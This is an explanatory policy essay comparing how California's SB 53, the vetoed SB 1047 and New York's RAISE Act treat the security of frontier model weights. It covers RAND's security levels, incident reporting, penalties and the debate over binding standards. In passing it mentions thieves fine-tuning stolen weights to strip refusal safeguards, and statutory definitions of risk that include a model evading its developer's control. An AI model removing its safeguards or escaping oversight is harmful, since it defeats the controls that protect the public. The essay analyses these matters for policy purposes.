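# How California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat the security of frontier AI model weights

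## Model weights and the security duty in California's vetoed bill

In 2025 California and New York passed the first US state laws on the largest AI models. California's is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois has since enacted its own law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The California and New York laws cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of their duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

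Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large frontier developer must publish how it protects its unreleased model weights from theft, and must then follow what it has published. Neither law sets a minimum level of protection. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set one in general terms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### What weights are and who might steal them

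Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. SB 1047 defined them in roughly this way, and SB 53 has nearly the same definition, which the National Law Review reproduces. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes of storage.

The most detailed public study of how to protect model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a nonprofit research organization. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model cost far less, an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the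 weights fit. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought a thief might be able to infer it from them.

Stolen model weights endanger the public because the developer loses control over how the model is used. A developer that offers a model over the internet can monitor what people do with it, block some requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this to a copy running on someone else's machines. A thief can also train the copy further to remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. SB 1047 accounted for this by including the removal of safeguards against hazardous misuse in its definition of "post-training modification."

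The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND knew of at least one permanent leak, and perhaps a second, of a model among the best of its day. It cited press reports on a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, after which guarding particular copies is pointless. RAND excluded such models from its study, and the later state laws likewise deal only with "unreleased" weights.

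Potential thieves include hobbyists, criminal groups, disgruntled employees and intelligence services. RAND interviewed more than 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights. Many are ordinary, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. An attacker can also avoid hacking by bribing or blackmailing an employee, or by getting an accomplice hired. RAND rated eight of the 38 as likely infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for state operations. The specialists broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. They agreed much less about what the most capable states can do, partly because those states' attacks seldom become public.

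RAND used this material to build a scale of five security levels. An SL1 system can likely stop amateurs, an SL2 system most opportunistic professionals, an SL3 system crime syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. An SL5 system could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The upper levels are the least settled, since some of the specialists thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

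The scale is still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended it to the techniques and know-how behind AI models without changing the levels for weights. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a group of more than 50 participants from AI companies, data centers and government is working on a standard for the top level. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker noted that companies do not state their level publicly, but guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

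### What SB 1047 required

Both houses of the California Legislature had passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), by the Senate vote on 29 August 2024. The bill would have applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, plus some expensive modified versions of them. After that, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold.

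The security duty was the first developer obligation listed in the bill, in section 22603(a)(1), which is reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill required a developer, before starting to train a covered model, to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" to prevent unauthorized access to the model, misuse of it, and unsafe modifications after training. The protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The duty also covered copies and modified versions that the developer controlled. The clause does not use the word "weights", but anyone who copies a model's weights without permission has gained unauthorized access to the model.

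SB 1047 defined an "advanced persistent threat", a standard term in computer security, as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that can combine several kinds of attack, including cyber, physical and deceptive ones. Such an adversary typically aims to establish and expand a presence in an organization's computer systems to extract information, disrupt the organization's work, or be in a position to do so later. RAND gives state actors as its example and notes that most such intrusions go undiscovered for years.

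The clause therefore covered attackers from the top of RAND's scale, whom no company could reliably keep out in 2024. But it required only "reasonable" protections given the risk, so a developer could have lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service and still have complied. SB 1047 named no security level or technical standard that would have counted as reasonable. Developers would have had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes technical standards. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would also have issued yearly guidance, which could have spelled out the duties in more detail. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, would have had to approve that guidance. Until then, a developer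 would have had to judge for itself what was reasonable, and a court might have disagreed.

The bill would also have required each developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance with the whole section, including the security clause. The auditor would have seen unredacted material and listed any instances of noncompliance. The developer would then have had to publish a redacted version of the audit report and give the full report to the state attorney general on request. A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance.

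SB 1047 would also have required developers to write a "safety and security protocol" describing in detail how they would meet their obligations, and to publish it with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and confidential information. The 2024 bill thus combined public disclosure of security practices with a duty to have adequate security.

The vetoed bill would have required developers to tell the attorney general about theft, unauthorized access, accidental release or "escape" of model weights within 72 hours of learning of the incident or having enough facts to reasonably believe it had happened. The incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but the harm did not have to occur first. SB 53 is narrower on this point. Its category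 for weight theft covers only thefts that result in death or bodily injury, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

The bill would have let the attorney general sue over violations. The largest civil penalties would have applied where a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the caps would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

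### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which in Newsom's view could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities, and to keep pace with the technology.

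Newsom did not object to the duty to protect models, and he did not mention cybersecurity protections, the audit or the reporting of stolen weights. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state has no role in matters with national security implications.

The governor's objections bear indirectly on the security clause. His objection about size applies, because the clause would have left a small but dangerous model unprotected. His objection about deployment applies less well, because the duty to secure a model began before training, when the model had no users and had not been deployed. A thief who takes the weights can also choose a high-risk use, whatever the developer had planned. The veto ended California's attempt at a binding security duty, but the governor stated no judgment on that duty.

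### Weight security as a subject for disclosure

In the same month, Newsom asked three scholars to help the state find another approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group released a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report takes no position on any particular bill and sets out principles under the motto "trust but verify".

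Bommasani and colleagues discuss weight security in the chapter on transparency, where they list areas in which the public knows too little about what developers do. Under the heading "Security practices", they call for transparency about developers' ability to "secure unreleased model weights from both company-internal and company-external exfiltration", meaning the unauthorized copying of data out of a system. They call this a clear priority because weights are valuable assets on which many other applications depend.

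Bommasani and colleagues cite RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* here as reference 112. RAND set out which measures would stop which attackers. Bommasani and colleagues instead draw several practices from the study, including insider threat detection, access controls and confidential computing (hardware that shields data during processing), and observe that it is unclear whether leading developers follow them. That is a good argument for disclosure, since a state that does not know what companies do can hardly tell whether it needs to require more, but it does not settle whether disclosure is enough. Their paragraph contains no counterpart to SB 1047's "reasonable" protections and does not mention advanced persistent threats.

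SB 53 uses similar framing and wording. Developers must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a note on the statute by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Both texts cover only unreleased weights, and both address threats from inside and outside the company. The similarity does not prove that legislators took the phrase from the report, since Bommasani and colleagues themselves point to earlier international commitments, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, that had already made the security of weights a priority.

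### From the veto to the RAISE Act

- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 17 June 2025: The working group publishes the California Report on Frontier AI Policy.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the original RAISE text, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- 29 September 2025: SB 53 becomes Chapter 138 of California's statutes for the year, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records.
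- 19 December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the original RAISE text after agreeing with lawmakers on changes.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the final version of the RAISE Act, a date that the law firm Davis Polk (2026) gives. This chapter amendment, a follow-up law containing the agreed changes, repeals the original text and replaces it.
- 17 November 2026: New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announces a unit to enforce the act, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).
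- 1 January 2027: The RAISE Act takes effect, and large frontier developers must have registered with the state.

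## What the California and New York laws say about weight security

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act each address weight security in a single, identically worded clause. The clause is one item in a list of subjects that a large frontier developer must cover in a published document. Its effect depends mostly on the surrounding provisions, which govern compliance with the document, redactions, incident reporting and fines.

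### The framework duty in SB 53

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework on its website, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA. The framework is a set of documented technical and organizational protocols for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers risks from storing a model as well as from using it, so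 badly guarded weights can be a source of catastrophic risk.

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. Item (a)(7), on unreleased model weights, covers unauthorized "modification" as well as "transfer", so it applies to tampering as well as copying. Other items affect weights indirectly. They require the developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how its internal governance ensures that it does all this.

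The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". It said developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

The law requires a developer to "comply with" its framework as well as disclose it. A developer that breaks its own framework is liable to a civil penalty, even if the weights were never compromised. For example, a company violates state law if its framework promises that no one can export weights without the approval of two employees, and it then lets one engineer export them alone. No California statute requires two approvals, but the state can enforce the rule because the developer put it in its framework.

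The developer also chooses how precise the rule is. If it promises only "appropriate access controls" in its framework, the attorney general would have to show that the controls were inappropriate by a standard the developer wrote. In SB 1047, the California Legislature guarded against this by requiring developers to state their commitments objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check them. SB 53 has no such requirement. A developer can lower its own standard, too. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no one has to accept the justification.

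A developer may redact from its published framework what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The passage on weight security is an obvious candidate for redaction, since a detailed account of a company's defenses would help an intruder. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general see the full text on request, SB 53 gives the state no such right, so the retained copy would matter mainly in an investigation or a lawsuit.

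SB 53 also bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. That exemption would not protect a company that claimed to encrypt its stored weights while knowing that it did not.

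Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a category for weight theft, but that category covers only thefts that result in death or bodily injury.

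Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only against large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $500 million or less in annual revenue must report a theft of model weights that causes death, but it faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't, and it does not have to publish a framework. Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that can be fined. The statute does not explain how to count violations, such as whether a month-long lapse is one violation or many.

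SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place, so it does not prevent an ordinary negligence claim against a careless company. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The legislature found that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but it did not make this a legal duty.

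### Which weights are "unreleased"

SB 53 defines "deploy" and "model weight" but not "unreleased". The gap matters for the most common commercial arrangement, in which a company sells access to a model over the internet but keeps the weights on servers it controls.

If "unreleased" describes the weights, the clause covers all weights the developer has not given out, including those behind a paid service. The drafting offers some support for this reading. "Deploy" is a defined term that means making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, and legislators could have used it to exclude models on sale but did not. The purpose of the clause also supports this reading, since a thief gains as much from a model that is on sale as from one that is about to be. In one summary, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection omitted the word and referred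 to safeguards that "protect model weights from unauthorized access or modification".

If "unreleased" instead describes the model, the duty ends at launch. SB 53 gives this reading some support too. When a developer deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the model's "release date", even if customers get only online access. The same committee called models at this stage "released".

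The broader reading is more convincing, because the narrower one would remove the clause's protection from a company's main products once they went on sale. But it still leaves hard cases, since a developer may store weights with a cloud company, lend a copy to an outside evaluator or install one on a customer's own machines. None of these copies is public, but the developer has given some of them to others. The definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation, while "unreleased" has no comparable exception.

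If a developer's framework covers all the weights it controls, the ambiguity has almost no effect, because the developer must comply with the whole framework. The ambiguity matters when a developer promises to protect weights only until launch.

### How SB 53 changed between July and September 2025

The same committee had analyzed an earlier version of the bill for a hearing on 16 July 2025, in a document also titled *SB 53* (2025). The two analyses show how much legislators narrowed the bill in its last two months. The committee attributed these changes to opponents' concerns.

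The most important change for weight security was to the definition of a critical safety incident, which developers had to report within 15 days. In July, the definition covered any unauthorized access to a model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, even if no one was hurt. By September, the bill counted these events only if they resulted in death or bodily injury.

Legislators also loosened the duty to describe security. The July version of the bill required a protocol that "describes in specific detail" the developer's cybersecurity practices and how it secured unreleased weights. The September version dropped "in specific detail" and required developers to describe only the cybersecurity practices that secure the weights. Business groups that wanted further changes thanked the bill's author for changing the level of detail, which suggests they expected the wording to matter.

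The July amendments would have introduced yearly independent audits from 2030, but the September version had none. The auditor would have checked whether a developer had substantially complied with its protocol and listed any passages too unclear to judge compliance. That list would have exposed vague promises about weights.

The September bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million but raised it for less serious violations. The July amendments reserved the $10 million fine for repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A first violation of that kind carried at most $1 million. The cap was $100,000 for a knowing violation without such a risk or an unknowing one with it, and $10,000 for an unknowing violation without it. In that lowest tier, a first offender could avoid the fine by correcting the problem within 30 days. The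 September bill replaced the tiers with a single cap of $1 million and no right to correct. The maximum fine for an accidental lapse in weight security that creates no such risk therefore rose from $10,000 to $1 million.

The September bill was also stricter about compliance. The July text required developers to write, implement and publish a protocol. The September bill added "comply with" to those duties and expressly made a breach of the framework punishable.

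### New York's original text

The original RAISE text was closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. These developers had to implement a written "safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model.

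The definition of that protocol required it to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" that, if successfully implemented, would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorized access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a listed weapon or a model's criminal conduct. A developer that accurately described weak protections would therefore not have had a valid protocol. The developer also had to implement "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not deploy a model that posed one.

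The New York text covered models "within the large developer's control", whether or not they were on sale, so it avoided the question over "unreleased". Its duties began later than those of SB 1047, which applied before training. The New York protocol was due before a developer deployed a model, and "deploy" included the company's own use of the model but not its training, development or evaluation. A developer could therefore have finished training its first frontier model before the protocol was due.

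The attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could have requested a fuller version of the protocol than the public saw, with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers would have had 72 hours to report theft of weights, unauthorized access to them, or their accidental release or escape, if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction that might have forced a developer to fix its security. The California committee's July analysis described the New York bill as also including independent audits, but the version that became law in December 2025 had none.

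### The amended RAISE Act

Governor Hochul and lawmakers had agreed on changes that would "substantially align" the RAISE Act with California's law, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January (New York State Assembly, 2026). The amendment repealed the original article, removing the standard of reasonable protection, the reference to sophisticated actors, the required safeguards, the state's access to the protocol and the provision for injunctions.

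New York's new weight clause copies California's word for word, including the undefined "unreleased", but the introduction to the list is different. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026), while SB 53 requires it only to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. New York adopted much of the phrase that California had dropped in September. A one-paragraph assurance that a company takes security seriously might satisfy California's law, but New York's attorney general could argue that it does not comply with New York's. "Handles" also suggests actual practice more strongly than "approaches" does. Neither word specifies how well a developer must protect its weights, and New York permits the same redactions as California, so a developer can write the detail and then redact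 much of it.

New York's reporting deadline is much shorter. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). But the amended Act uses California's definition of an incident, as the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) shows, so a theft of weights counts under the category for such thefts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The amendments dropped the original text's test of increased risk but kept its 72-hour deadline. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), and again apply only to large frontier developers.

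Unlike California, New York allows the office that administers its law to consider further reporting and publication requirements. *Rulemaking authority* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives this power to an office within the Department of Financial Services, and the requirements may include filing frameworks and post-incident information. The Act lets developers redact documents they "publish", so the office could perhaps ask for an unredacted copy, though the section leaves this unclear. The Act's own exemption from public records requests covers incident reports and assessments of internal use but does not mention frameworks, which might make developers reluctant to file full ones.

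The rulemaking section mentions reporting and publication, but not minimum levels of security. On 15 May 2026 Andrew Gounardes, the lead sponsor of the original bill, introduced a bill that would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk (New York State Senate, 2026). This suggests that the amended Act does not already set minimum standards, since the new bill would add little if it did.

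### One theft under four texts

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model that a large developer uses for its own work but has not released. The developer operates in both states and soon discovers the theft. At first nobody is hurt, but the thief later uses the copy to disable a hospital's computers, which injures a patient. The table treats each text as if it were in force.

| Text | Must the developer report the theft while nobody is hurt? | What could the state penalize at that point? | What changes after the injury? |
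|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes, within 72 hours, if the theft demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Failure to take reasonable protections; a missed report | If a violation caused the injury, fines of up to 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for repeats |
| Original RAISE text | Yes, within 72 hours, if the theft gives demonstrable evidence of increased risk | A protocol without reasonable protections, or one not carried out; missing safeguards; a missed report. Up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeats | Same duties and caps, though the injury could make a violation more severe |
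| SB 53 | No | A missing or broken framework; false statements. Up to $1 million per violation | Report due within 15 days of discovery; a missed report can also be fined |
| Amended RAISE Act | No | As under SB 53, but up to $3 million for repeats | Report due within 72 hours; a missed report can also be fined |

Under SB 1047, an earlier California bill, the attorney general might have sought the largest fines even before any injury occurred, because a theft of weights might have counted as theft of property. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the theft itself is not a violation. A developer whose weights were stolen would owe no fine if it had faithfully followed its own framework, even a weak one.

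The 24-hour rule for imminent danger leaves the gap in reporting open. In both states, the rule applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft of weights counts as such an incident only once it has caused death or injury. A company that learns that a dangerous group has its weights therefore has no clear duty under this rule to warn anyone before someone is hurt or killed. California's July bill would have required a warning because it counted the theft itself as an incident.

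Even after the injury, the developer may not know that it has to file a report, because someone would first have to trace the hospital attack to the stolen copy. The threshold would be far higher if the thief used the model only to steal money. The developer would then have to report the harm only if a catastrophic risk had materialized, which requires more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident of a listed kind.

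SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which are part of the Labor Code, contain a second, broader definition of a critical safety incident. It includes a theft of weights that results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, but it does not widen the company's duty to report. An employee who guards weights against a thief likely to use them for fraud would qualify. If that employee had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken its published security commitments, they could tell the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. In the example, the state might learn of the theft this way even if nobody had yet been hurt. The July bill would also have protected contractors, but the final law covers only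 employees. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

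## Disclosure, a binding standard, or no state law

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act let each large developer decide how well to protect its weights. Supporters of disclosure accept this, at least for now, because they think the state must learn what developers do before it can regulate them well. Some critics want the law to set a minimum level of protection, and others want no state rule. Most arguments on all sides are about frontier AI laws in general, and only a few are specific to weights.

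### The case for disclosure

Bommasani and colleagues, whose 2025 report shaped the debate in California, summed up their approach as "trust but verify". According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington research organization CSIS, the 2025 report presents transparency as a way to advance safety research. The 2025 report also recommends outside evaluation and whistleblower protections.

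Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that someone independent must check what companies claim, a passage the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes against SB 53. Their example was the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding even though the evidence was available. California's legislators kept the disclosure and whistleblower protection but dropped the audits, so SB 53 requires less verification than their report recommends.

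There was also a political case for disclosure. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the focus on transparency in SB 53 and similar bills partly to the controversy over SB 1047, and noted that the new bills left out some of its most disputed provisions, such as liability for developers. CSIS similarly found that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while the ones that became law were modest and resembled what companies already did. Legislators therefore had a good reason to choose disclosure bills, but this is not evidence that disclosure keeps weights safe.

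John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argued in October 2026 that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". This is persuasive against a statute that lists particular products or techniques, but less so against a duty of "reasonable" protection like the one in SB 1047, since what counts as reasonable changes with industry practice. Companies also used some of the basic defenses, such as encrypting files and limiting who could copy them, long before they had model weights to protect.

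Attackers' tools are changing faster. CSIS describes reports that Anthropic's Mythos model, released to a restricted group in April 2026, could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. A fixed list of defenses would become outdated against such tools, but so would a framework that its developer reviews only once a year.

Some of the companies that SB 53 regulates also favor disclosure. Anthropic endorsed the bill and had already proposed its own transparency framework, which would apply only to the largest developers and could be used at the state, federal or international level. Brookings, another Washington research organization, observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do, which makes competition fairer. A company that spends heavily on security then has less reason to fear that a rival will quietly spend less. However, a rule that matches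 existing practice mainly stops companies from getting worse, and SB 53 still lets a company lower its standard if it publishes the change and a justification. Anthropic's proposal was also the only one of the nine frameworks CSIS reviewed that had no security measures, which CSIS called surprising.

In *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, the free-market R Street Institute warns that detailed public reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. This concern applies to weights more than to most other subjects. Both state laws address it by allowing redactions, but redactions weaken the case for disclosure. Outside experts can criticize a company's plan for testing a model if they can read it, but they can't do the same for a security plan if the company has removed the parts that matter. The state has no general right to see the full text either.

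### The case for a binding standard

In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against using SB 53 as the model for a federal law. It called SB 53 a good first step and quoted Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". It said the law lacks verification, standards, a way to update the rules, and an emergency response.

The point about verification is stronger for weights than for frontier AI in general. The group wrote that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to learn that a company had broken its commitments. Researchers can probe a public model for dangerous behavior, but they cannot tell from the outside whether its developer encrypts the weights or checks who has copied them.

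On standards, the group objected that a company could comply with SB 53 while openly admitting that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks. A defender of disclosure could reply that few companies would publish such an admission, since customers and investors would read it and a plaintiff could quote it in a negligence suit. Developers also have a strong interest in protecting weights that are very expensive to train, but each developer mainly considers its own losses from a theft. If a thief uses the model to attack a hospital or a power grid, other people bear most of the harm, so even a prudent company may spend less on security than the public would want. This is the best argument for a legal minimum standard for weight security, and disclosure addresses the problem only if public pressure makes companies spend more.

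The other two criticisms matter less for weight security. The group conceded that California can amend its laws fairly easily, so the difficulty of updating SB 53 is mainly a reason not to copy it into federal law. Emergency powers would let a government restrict a model that its developer still controls, but would not recover a stolen copy.

As an alternative, the group praised the original text of New York's RAISE Act for requiring reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and safeguards, which it said "would provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public". The amended Act dropped those duties, so the praise does not apply to it.

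The original bill's sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both supported a binding standard. Bores later introduced the amendment that removed it, while Gounardes has introduced a bill to restore minimum standards. CSIS reports that an early version of RAISE required outside evaluation, but the requirement met "fierce opposition" and was removed before signing. CSIS also considers the later loss of the whistleblower protections a missed opportunity.

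Two Republican members of Congress also objected to the RAISE Act and a Colorado law in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They wrote on 19 February 2026, after Hochul had signed the original text of RAISE but before she signed its replacement, and warned of "a growing patchwork of conflicting state AI laws" (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026). Lawmakers had already introduced the changes to RAISE in January, so the letter cannot be the reason New York agreed to them.

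*California's Disclosure Gambit*, an essay on Stanford Law School's website, makes the broadest case against relying on disclosure. In its account, such laws assume that once information is public, customers, investors and reputational concerns will discipline companies without much help from the state. The essay questions this assumption, pointing out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity. It argues that disclosure works only alongside enforcement and performance standards. It also criticizes the penalties as possibly trivial for such large companies, and notes that injured people cannot sue under the statute.

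The examples show that disclosure can fail to prevent a disaster, but not that it has no effect or that a performance standard would have done better. The essay also treats SB 53 as a law that requires companies to describe their practices, and does not discuss their duty to comply with the frameworks they publish, which the state can enforce. It does not discuss weights, but its theory of public pressure fits weight security poorly because customers and investors can't react to information that a company has redacted.

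### The case against state law

Two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53. President Donald Trump argued against state AI rules in general in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order he signed on 11 December 2025. He argued that fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce.

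The complaint about bias doesn't concern weights, and the one about start-ups has little to do with these two laws, since only companies with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a framework. The patchwork argument is also weak for weight security. California and New York use the same words for the security of unreleased weights, so a developer can write one passage for both, although New York requires more detail. The argument would be stronger if other states set conflicting technical standards, because running a different secure system for each state is much harder than keeping the weights in one.

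Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at R Street, told Congress that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). He counted more than 1,000 pending AI bills nationwide, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Few people outside California and New York voted for the legislators who wrote these laws, yet a developer that secures its weights to comply with them secures them everywhere. CSIS sees an advantage in state legislation, describing the states as test beds whose experiments can show Congress what works.

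The most capable thieves of model weights work for foreign governments, and federal agencies know far more about them than a state attorney general does. RAND thought that the highest level of protection would probably require those agencies' help. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also calls for preventing others from stealing advanced American technology, as CSIS notes. Opponents of state rules could use these points to make a stronger argument than any in the executive order. That argument would support federal help and perhaps a federal standard, but it would not show that the country is safer without a state rule while no federal one exists.

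In the order, Trump also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel developers to "disclose or report information" in violation of the First Amendment. A rule that requires a company to publish a statement is more open to this objection than one that requires it to secure its weights. By moving from SB 1047 to SB 53, California may have reduced political opposition but increased this legal risk.

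### Where federal preemption stands

As of 29 November 2026, Congress had passed no statute that preempts, or overrides, state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it.

The executive order did not overturn any state law, as the law firm Taft explains in *Executive Order 14365*, but it told federal agencies to act. The Justice Department set up a task force on 9 January 2026 to challenge state laws in court. The Commerce Department was due to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March but still had not done so in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The delay affects other parts of the order. States on the list would lose some federal broadband money, and its publication would begin the period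 for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws.

The courts have not settled the matter either. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but Colorado replaced that law in May before any court had ruled. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

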